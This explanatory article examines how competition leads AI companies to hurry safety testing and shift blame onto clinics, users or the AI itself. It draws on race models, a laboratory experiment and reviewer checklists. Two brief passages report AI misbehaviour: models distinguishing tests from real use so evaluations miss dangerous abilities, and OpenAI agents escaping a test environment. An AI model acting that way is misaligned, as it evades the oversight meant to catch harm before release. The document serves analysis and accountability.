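# Speed over safety and shifted blame in AI development and deployment

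## What hurried safety work and shifted blame are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete partly on speed, and checking that a system is safe takes time. A company that cuts these checks short can expose other people to harm. If harm occurs, the company may try to blame a customer, a supplier, a user or the AI system itself. This is called responsibility laundering. The same few decisions can lead to both hurried safety work and shifted blame.

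In a hypothetical case, a company sells clinics an AI assistant that answers patients' messages. It plans twelve weeks of testing, but when a rival announces a launch date, the chief executive cuts this to six weeks and drops the tests on children's doses. Two months after release, the assistant replies to a mother's message about her four-year-old with the adult dose of a painkiller, and the child ends up in hospital. The company blames the clinic, because the contract requires the clinic's nurses to check every reply. But the company sold the product as a way to save nurses' time, and it set the software to send each reply after twenty seconds unless a nurse steps in. The clinic agreed to check the replies but had no realistic way to do so, and nobody had told it about the dropped tests.

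### Safety work and justified speed

Safety work is whatever a company does to find out how its system could cause harm and to make that harm less frequent or less severe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practices. Developers run evaluations, which are set tasks that measure what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weak points. They add safeguards such as content filters and limits on who gets access, secure the model against theft, and monitor it once it is in use. Some write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Delaying a release also counts as safety work, because a test is of little use if the company has already committed to the release date.

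More of this work does not automatically make a system safer. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these practices reduce risk in the real world, and they report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. Counting weeks is therefore a crude way to measure safety work. The six lost weeks in the example matter because they contained the tests on children's doses.

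A company can also move fast without hurrying its safety work. It can run tests side by side, drop a test that duplicates another, or start with a few clinics where a nurse has time to read every reply. None of these steps shifts risk onto anyone. One workable standard is whether the company would have released on the same day if it had to bear all of any resulting harm itself. If it would have waited, it released sooner by shifting risk onto other people.

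Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision, rather than on the decision-maker. Suppose six more weeks of testing would cost the company $2 million in lost sales and prevent, on average, $5 million of harm to patients. If the company expects to pay for only $1 million of that harm, skipping the tests leaves it $1 million better off, while patients and clinics bear the other $4 million. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure and add that the incentive to invest in safety weakens further when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

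Delaying a release can also harm patients. If six weeks without the assistant would cost them $4 million in slower answers and missed care, then testing costs $6 million in total to prevent $5 million of harm, and releasing on time looks right. But counting all of the company's lost sales overstates the cost of delay, because some of those sales would go to a competitor, which hurts the company but not the public. The patients who gain from an early release also may not be the ones it injures.

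Delay may also hand the lead to a rival that tests even less. This argument is serious, but it depends on the rival being less careful and on the lead affecting what customers use or how other companies behave. Every competitor can also make the same argument about its rivals. Two companies may both prefer that both test for twelve weeks, yet each may cut to six because it expects the other to. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what suits it best and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure on governments that treat AI as a matter of national strategy, and researchers have built formal models of such races.

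### The parties and what each can control

Deciding who put a risk on whom requires knowing who could have done something about it. An AI product usually reaches the public through a supply chain of several organisations. The table lists the main parties, using the clinic example.

| Party | In the example | What it can normally control | What it often does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | The company that trained the underlying model | Training, tests of the model, built-in limits, what it discloses to buyers | How each buyer will use the model |
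| Vendor | The company that built and sold the assistant | Product design, default settings, tests for the intended use, sales claims | Weaknesses the developer has not disclosed |
| Deployer | The clinic | Whether to buy, which tasks to hand over, staffing and local checks | Which tests the vendor or developer skipped |
| Operator | The nurse | Single replies, given enough time and the authority to stop them | Why the system produced a reply |
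| User | The mother | What she asks and whether she acts on the answer | Whether anyone checked it |
| Affected person | The child | Usually nothing | Often, that an AI system was involved at all |

In practice, one organisation may hold several positions in the chain at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Terms also vary. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the European Union's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party they call the user. Anyone reading a contract or a statute should therefore check which party each term refers to.

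The main difficulty is that knowledge and control are divided among different parties. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limits and common failures but not how the models will eventually be used. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about faults that others found earlier. Reed and colleagues conclude that giving one party every duty would make it liable for things it could neither know nor control. They would keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, and add duties for others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and power to prevent harm.

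Sometimes several parties could act, but one could do so far more reliably. A developer can limit a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data for everybody at once, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns against relying on each downstream company to build its own overlapping safeguard. In some settings, software providers have nonetheless made end users responsible for managing risk. The same paper notes that this can undermine safety when those given the duty lack practical control, as the clinic's nurses do here.

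### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People who argue over who is "responsible" for a harm often mean different things by the word. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several senses, each with its own conditions.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. On the test they adopt, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome. An outcome can have many causes, and here they include the chief executive's cut, the twenty-second timer, the reply the nurse missed, the mother's decision to give the medicine and the assistant's output. Being a cause does not by itself make anyone blameworthy.

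Moral responsibility also requires that the person could have acted otherwise, was not under duress, and could have foreseen what might follow. To deserve blame, the person must also have failed in a duty or in the care owed to others. A nurse with forty messages and twenty seconds for each barely has the control that responsibility requires. The chief executive clearly has it, and could easily have foreseen that parents would ask about children. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause but cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it is not a moral agent and no legal system treats it as a person.

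Legal responsibility varies by jurisdiction. Under the common law of negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Other rules don't require personal fault. Strict product liability can make a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care, and vicarious liability can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong. So whether a company owes compensation doesn't settle whether it deserves blame.

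Porter and colleagues also distinguish role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. This sense is forward-looking, so a board or an auditor can use it before anything goes wrong. Porter's team asks whether the duty is clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The nurses' duty to check every reply is clear enough but not achievable. One of the team's examples of a conflict is an engineer whose orders to deliver on time clash with the duty to make the product acceptably safe.

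Blame is also separate from the duty to put things right. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to harm into four kinds. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from occurring. The assistant's vendor could switch off automatic sending the same afternoon, send corrected doses to other families, pay the hospital bill and run the missing tests while still disputing how much of the fault is the clinic's. Paying the bill would also not excuse the vendor from explaining why it cut the tests.

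### Laundering, delegation and honest dispute

Responsibility laundering means making a harm appear to be someone else's or something else's doing, so that those who controlled it escape blame or cost. The definition depends on who had control. Delegating a task to another person or a machine is ordinary, and usually nobody is hiding anything by doing so.

Philosophers have a narrower term, agency laundering, for letting a technology or process take an action so as to obscure one's own moral responsibility. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish it from honest delegation with the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she appoints a committee whose verdict she already knows, then tells them that the committee decided. In a second version, the chair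 expects the same verdict but sets up the committee because she believes in shared governance. The vote may be the same in both versions, but the first chair owes her colleagues an explanation for the outcome she engineered, while the second owes them one only for forming the committee.

Outsiders rarely know people's motives, so an auditor needs signs that can be checked. A useful one is whether the delegate could have decided otherwise and had enough time and information to do so. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly requires that responsibility rest with people who have both discretion and reason to fear punishment, but the nurses have no discretion, only reason to fear punishment.

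Contracts raise the same issue on a larger scale. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a legal statement on AI harms under English law. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, summarises the taskforce's view that contract will probably be the main way to allocate liability for AI, with negligence applying where there is no contract. A vendor may honestly leave the checking to a clinic that knows the risks, has the staff and pays a lower price in return. But the child signed nothing, and Porter and colleagues note that contractual duties run only between the parties, with very limited exceptions. Whether the vendor wronged the child therefore remains open, even if the contract settles which business finally pays.

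In an honest dispute, the parties disagree about facts or duties and leave the evidence open to inspection. A party that loses such a dispute is not a launderer just because it was wrong. Suppose the clinic had switched off a warning about children's doses. The vendor would then have a real complaint, and could pursue it honestly by handing over its logs and admitting which tests it had dropped. If it publicised the clinic's mistake and kept quiet about its own, it would be laundering, even though its accusation was true. Rubel and colleagues argue similarly about Facebook's advertising system that wrongdoing by others is little evidence of the company's own responsibility or lack of it.

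A responsibility gap, by contrast, is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame, such as control and knowledge. Rubel and colleagues take an example from earlier debate, an AI toy that knocks over a child while learning its way around a new home. If the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, people are answerable for that decision, even if nobody could have predicted the toy's exact movement. Pleading that the machine was unpredictable is then laundering. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether true responsibility gaps exist.

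Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, arguing that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They accept that changing the arrangement can restore accountability. The two views can both be true, because even where nobody can answer for a particular output, somebody may have to answer for setting up or keeping the arrangement that produced it.

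### How the two problems feed each other

The vendor in the example skipped its tests because it expected to pay only $1 million of the harm. That figure depended partly on the clause about nurses. Without the clause, the vendor might have expected to pay $3 million, which would have given it a financial reason to run the $2 million tests. The ability to shift blame therefore affected the vendor's decision before any harm occurred. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues similarly that, for automated decisions in general, an old incentive to be cautious weakens if developers expect no one to go to prison and authorities struggle to impose fines. This reasoning is based on incentives, not on data about how companies behave.

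Haste also makes it easier to shift blame. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. In their account, competition leads to secrecy, secrecy leads to systems that outsiders cannot understand, and those systems lead to shifted accountability. Long supply chains make this worse, since each company involved can blame the others. The researchers kept a link between two conditions only if at least three passages supported it. This is reasonable evidence that scholars and practitioners recognise the pattern, but it does not show how often the pattern occurs.

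A company can also try to avoid blame more crudely, by skipping a test and later saying that it did not know, since blame usually requires knowledge. On Rubel and colleagues' account, this defence rarely works, because knowledge includes what a company could have found out under reasonable conditions.

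## How competition rewards cutting safety

The clinic assistant's vendor skipped its tests because it expected to pay for only part of the harm. Competition gives a firm another reason to hurry, because customers who sign up with a rival during the extra weeks of testing may never switch. Economists have modeled this pressure in many ways and disagree about its strength and even its direction. Much of the disagreement is about how much a firm gains by being first and who pays for an accident.

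### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms are about to release competing AI products in a market worth 100. Each can run its full tests or hurry. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one hurries, it releases first and takes 80, leaving 20 for the other. An accident at either firm wipes out both firms' earnings, perhaps because customers lose faith in this type of product. Each firm adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of an accident if it runs its full tests and 15 if it hurries.

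If both test, the total risk is 5%, so each firm can expect 95% of 50, or 47.5. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival tests | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 47.5 | 16.5 |
| It hurries | 66 | 35 |

A firm's expected payoff is 18.5 higher if it hurries, whatever its rival does. Against a rival that tests, hurrying wins the firm another 30 of the market, worth 28.5 after the 5% risk, while the added danger reduces its expected payoff by only 10. The rival loses far more, as its expected payoff falls from 47.5 to 16.5. So both firms hurry and have an expected payoff of 35 each, though each could have had 47.5 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem.

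The result depends on how much the early firm gains by being first. If it took less than about 58 of the 100, testing would pay better whatever the rival did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly disputes the payoffs for states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. It argues that racing adds to the risks, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Anyone judging a firm's claim that it had to hurry therefore needs to estimate how much the firm would have lost by coming second.

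Now suppose an accident also does 300 of harm to outsiders. The expected harm to them is 15 if both firms test and 90 if both hurry, but the table stays the same as long as the firms pay none of it. If each firm instead pays a share *s* of the harm its own product causes, a firm that tests expects to pay 7.5*s* and a firm that hurries expects to pay 45*s*. Hurrying still brings in 18.5 more before these payments but adds 37.5*s* to them, so testing is more profitable once *s* exceeds about 0.49.

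Shifting blame lowers *s*. If each firm had to pay 60% of the harm, then against a rival that tests, testing would be worth 43 and hurrying 39. If the firm can pass a quarter of its share to its customers by contract, that share drops to 45%, and hurrying is again worth more, at about 45.8 to 44.1. This happens whenever the firm's share falls below the threshold, even if the firm is still responsible for some of the harm.

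A larger potential disaster does not necessarily make firms more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor, so the loss cancels out when each firm decides how soon to deploy. In the paper's two-firm example, the shared loss still deters firms slightly from rushing, because each firm's own haste adds to the risk.

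### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise, it ends in a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

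Success is worth 1 to the winner, and its value to the losers depends on enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A higher *μ* increases it, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting safety.

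Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model of the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
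| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the outcome is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When all capabilities are known, a narrower lead makes the winner less safe, because the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*.

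Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Because enmity matters so much, sharing the prize can make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which the winner has pledged to give part of its gains to good causes. If the winner gave half to causes that its rivals valued as highly as winning themselves, effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5, the move from the table's top row to its bottom row.

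Nobody in this race can shift blame, because the winner loses everything it hoped to gain if there is a disaster, but the teams still cut safety. Making firms pay for the harm they cause would therefore not always remove the pressure to race, particularly where the harm is too large for any firm to pay for.

### The number of firms

A firm that uses engineers and computing power for speed has less left for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide these resources. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

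They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, achieving AGI changes from an expected gain for a firm to an expected loss, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. By this reasoning, a chief executive can sincerely warn about the technology, ask for rules that bind everyone and still spend billions on building it.

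In the model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when the number of competitors is above the critical number. With fewer competitors, extra resources can lower the risk by leaving room for safety work as well as speed, so rationing computing power could backfire. The model includes no estimate of whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular restriction would help.

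### When two firms can hold back

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real firms can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, *g*, which is slower than full-speed development. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and it would end both firms' profits permanently.

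In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. They express the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would earn more by racing, however the other responded. Above 1, constant racing by both is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or a safe pace can last once both firms expect it. Both prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit,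 against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Even this 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going.

Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

Secrecy can undermine pacing. If a rival can see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, the firm can race unseen and build a lead before the rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, a long delay before deployment can destroy pacing that prompt deployment would have sustained.

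This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who conclude that knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger. The results differ because a team in a race with a single decision can use that knowledge only to judge how much safety to give up, whereas firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to detect and respond to a rival that speeds up. Frontier developers release models repeatedly, so the second setting fits them better, provided that they can see one another's internal progress.

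### Releasing too early or waiting for others

Competition over a release date can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a product that may be unsafe. A firm can release its product at once and learn from what happens, or spend the first period on beta testing. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. If a firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters. If the product proves unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it.

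If the test is perfect, early release teaches a firm nothing that it could not have learned in private. Choi and colleagues also assume that releasing an untested product loses money on average in the first period, so two firms acting together would wait. Competing firms may both release anyway, because each wants the first mover's larger share.

Competing firms are more tempted to cut safety when their products are similar, for instance because they built on similar models. The more similar the products, the more likely they are to be both safe or both unsafe. A head start matters most if both are safe, since an unsafe rival would leave the market anyway.

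When the tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect. Each firm can learn about the risk from a rival's release, so each would like the other to go first. Fewer firms may then release early than would maximise their joint profit, and everyone learns about the risk later. Choi and colleagues find that, as a product becomes more likely to be unsafe, the outcome shifts from a premature race to too little early release. If the risk is high enough, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

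In some cases both firms would wait if each expected the other to wait, but both release because each expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues attribute such races to "fear of missing out". The races depend as much on the firms' beliefs about each other as on the commercial facts, so a false rumour about a competitor's launch could start one.

The results also suggest that making a firm pay for all the harm it does can make it too cautious. A firm ignores part of the harm, but it also ignores the benefit to its customers. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, a single firm chooses the right release date when it pays for a third of the harm. With two firms, setting the right share is not enough, because each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

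### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the AI race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Faster research brings the commercial prize closer but leaves less time to build up safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins all three.

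| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

To separate the causes, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, for a developer to accept the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing developer requires about 8.3 points: 0.25 for the delayed profits, 0.5 because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 because of the contest for the prize.

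The contest's share of the whole gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, 91% of the gap disappears. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it adds, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores most of the danger it creates is freer to chase the prize. The same interaction appeared in the two-firm example, where a lower *s* brought back the incentive to hurry.

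These figures describe a scenario whose inputs are mostly assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of what is at stake and that racing developers devote half their computing power to capability research. He then sets the strength of the contest to whatever level produces that share of computing power. The 7.5 points are therefore what remains after accounting for the other causes, and they cannot show that competition drives real developers this hard.

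The results also change with the level of danger. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If the risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing behaviour, however strong the contest. It supports the claim that competition and uncounted harm can together produce a much faster race than either alone, but it gives much weaker support to any particular percentage.

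In Gan's model, developers also race harder as their number grows. Two developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% risk, while four or five spend 95% and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that each developer's own share of the danger shrinks as others join. If that share stays fixed, each developer may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

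Extra safety work makes speed less dangerous and so more attractive, which offsets part of the benefit. If all three developers raise the share of computing power they give to safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise capability research to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, because it covers safety audits but not speed.

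Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about what one firm can do alone. In their model, if a firm credibly commits to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan finds a much smaller effect. When one developer cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would bring.

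In Gan's model, when one firm shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business and speed up if it is small. His main case lies exactly on the border, where they do not react. A board that hopes to lead by example therefore needs evidence of how its rivals would respond. Restraint may still be worthwhile even if rivals do not follow, because it reduces the danger the firm itself adds.

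### When competition raises safety spending

Competition can also push firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such errors rarer.

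An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. With three agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a given cut in accident costs is worth two-thirds more to the agency that makes it than to the industry as a whole. The difference comes from sales its rivals lose. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they set their spending together to maximise joint profit.

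Tsoy's model differs from the race models mainly because its agencies bear the losses from their own accidents, so safety helps them compete. In the race models, safety takes time or resources that a firm needs to win, and much of the benefit goes to others. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. If the agencies could shift their accident losses to customers, the same market could reward neglecting safety.

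Tsoy compares competing agencies with the same agencies acting together, so the result is limited evidence about the effect of adding competitors. When more agencies enter the market, each sells less and has less reason to invest, so total safety training can fall until the supplier's own investment takes over. The supplier may also spend too little on safety, because it must bargain over its fees and keeps only part of the benefit it creates. Careful deployers can therefore still depend on a model whose developer invested too little in safety.

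### A race in the laboratory

These models all assume that decision-makers work out what serves them best and do it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the actual choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play currency.

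A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In an average race, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Participants often chose Unsafe even in the 90% group.

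Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected fewer Unsafe choices with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later, so it was not part of that planned comparison. They also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

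The clearest other pattern was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. This evidence is weaker, because the link with race position was statistically significant in the full analysis only when the researchers also accounted for each player's first move.

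These findings came from a search made after the predictions failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. They also do not establish cause, since each player's moves depended on what had happened earlier in the race. Still, they fit Choi and colleagues' account, in which firms hurry because they expect a rival to hurry.

A laboratory game can show how people respond to known payoffs and reveal when a model gets their behaviour wrong, but it cannot show how much safety work a real firm would drop. Firms have boards, regulators and reputations, face many rivals at once, and rarely know the odds. This experiment also cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe choices, because nobody played without a rival. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and players could not blame anyone else, so the experiment did not test whether the chance to shift blame makes people hurry.

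## How to tell whether a release was hurried

A company's own records can often show how much safety work it dropped before a release. A reviewer should first look for pressure on the people who set the release date, then reconstruct what they did between the first test plan and the final approval. The pressures show which records to read most closely. For example, if a rival announced a product on 3 March, the reviewer should compare schedules from before and after that day.

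To conclude that a company hurried a release, a reviewer needs evidence that, to meet a date, it cut safety work it had thought necessary or set aside a warning. Pressure is not enough, because it is only a motive and nearly every competing company has one. Short testing is not enough either, because a good test can be quick. In the clinic example, the best evidence would be the two test plans, one for twelve weeks and one for six, and a message from the chief executive that mentions the rival's launch.

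### Pressure on the organisation

| Sign | What it proves | What could explain it innocently | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders fix the launch date before testing ends | Testers had to fit their work to the date | Leaders were ready to move the date or release an older version | The launch decision and any fallback plan |
| The schedule changes soon after a rival's announcement | The company may have reacted to the rival | Managers had already planned the change | Every version of the schedule, with dates |
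| A funding round or stock market listing is close | Managers gain from having a new product to show | The product was due then anyway | Promises made to investors |
| Pay depends on growth | Individuals gain from a release | Their pay also falls after a serious failure | Bonus terms and the dates when staff may sell shares |
| Safety staff report to the head of a product | The person who wants the launch also manages those who might object | Safety staff can also go straight to the board | Past objections and what came of them |

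Financial pressure on the leading developers grew during 2026. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars and faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify them. When Anthropic filed for its listing in October, Primack (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the large AI companies need more investment because their revenue is not keeping up with their spending. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

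These reports establish a motive, but none of them connects a stock market listing to a shortened test. A listing can also encourage caution, since shareholders lose money if a model causes a disaster. It gives reviewers more to read as well, because listed companies must tell investors about serious risks.

The timing of share sales matters too. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the company's first day of trading. An employee who sells soon after a successful launch keeps the gain even if harm comes to light a year later, though any shares they still hold would lose value with everyone else's.

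Companies under this kind of pressure do sometimes stop. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, while it was preparing to go public, after its agents escaped a test environment again. This was the second such pause in three months, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

Resignations over safety are another sign of internal pressure. A *Washington Post* investigation, carried by the Sun Journal in July 2024, describes several departures from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after a major launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, also left that year over safety concerns, as Mills reports. By September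 2026, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were making similar complaints, according to the Straits Times column *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026).

Resignations like these prove that someone with inside knowledge objected strongly enough to leave, but not that a particular release was unsafe. Saunders's complaint is the most useful because it describes a practice that a reviewer could check against test logs. People who resign can also have mixed motives. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and left in the same month, had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier.

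Silence from the remaining staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public about risks.

### The record of the release

After looking for pressure, the reviewer puts the events before the release in order of date. Six things are worth establishing.

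| What to establish | Warning sign | What it proves | What could explain it innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of testing | Fewer than for earlier models | Testers had less time | More testers, better tools or a smaller change to the model |
| Version tested | Developers changed the model after the tests | The results describe a slightly different system | The change was minor and testers repeated the main tests |
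| Date of the system card | Late or missing | Outsiders could not check the tests at release | The tests were complete but the document was not |
| Open findings | A serious problem that nobody had fixed or ruled out | The company released a model with a known problem | A safeguard outside the model deals with it |
| Approval | No signature, or one that predates the results | The signer did not rely on the final results | The signer set conditions and later confirmed them |
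| Exceptions | Somebody waived a test or rule | The company departed from its own standard | The rule did not fit the product, and somebody wrote down why before release |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card.

A missing record does not by itself show that a release was hurried. A small company may approve a release in a conversation and write nothing down, which is poor practice but not haste. A missing record is stronger evidence of haste if the company kept the same kind of record for earlier releases.

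### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, in May 2024. According to the Sun Journal investigation, the company's leaders set the launch date, and testers then squeezed the checks for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before those checks began. Three people told the newspaper anonymously that some safety staff had felt pressured to hurry, and one said, "We basically failed at the process."

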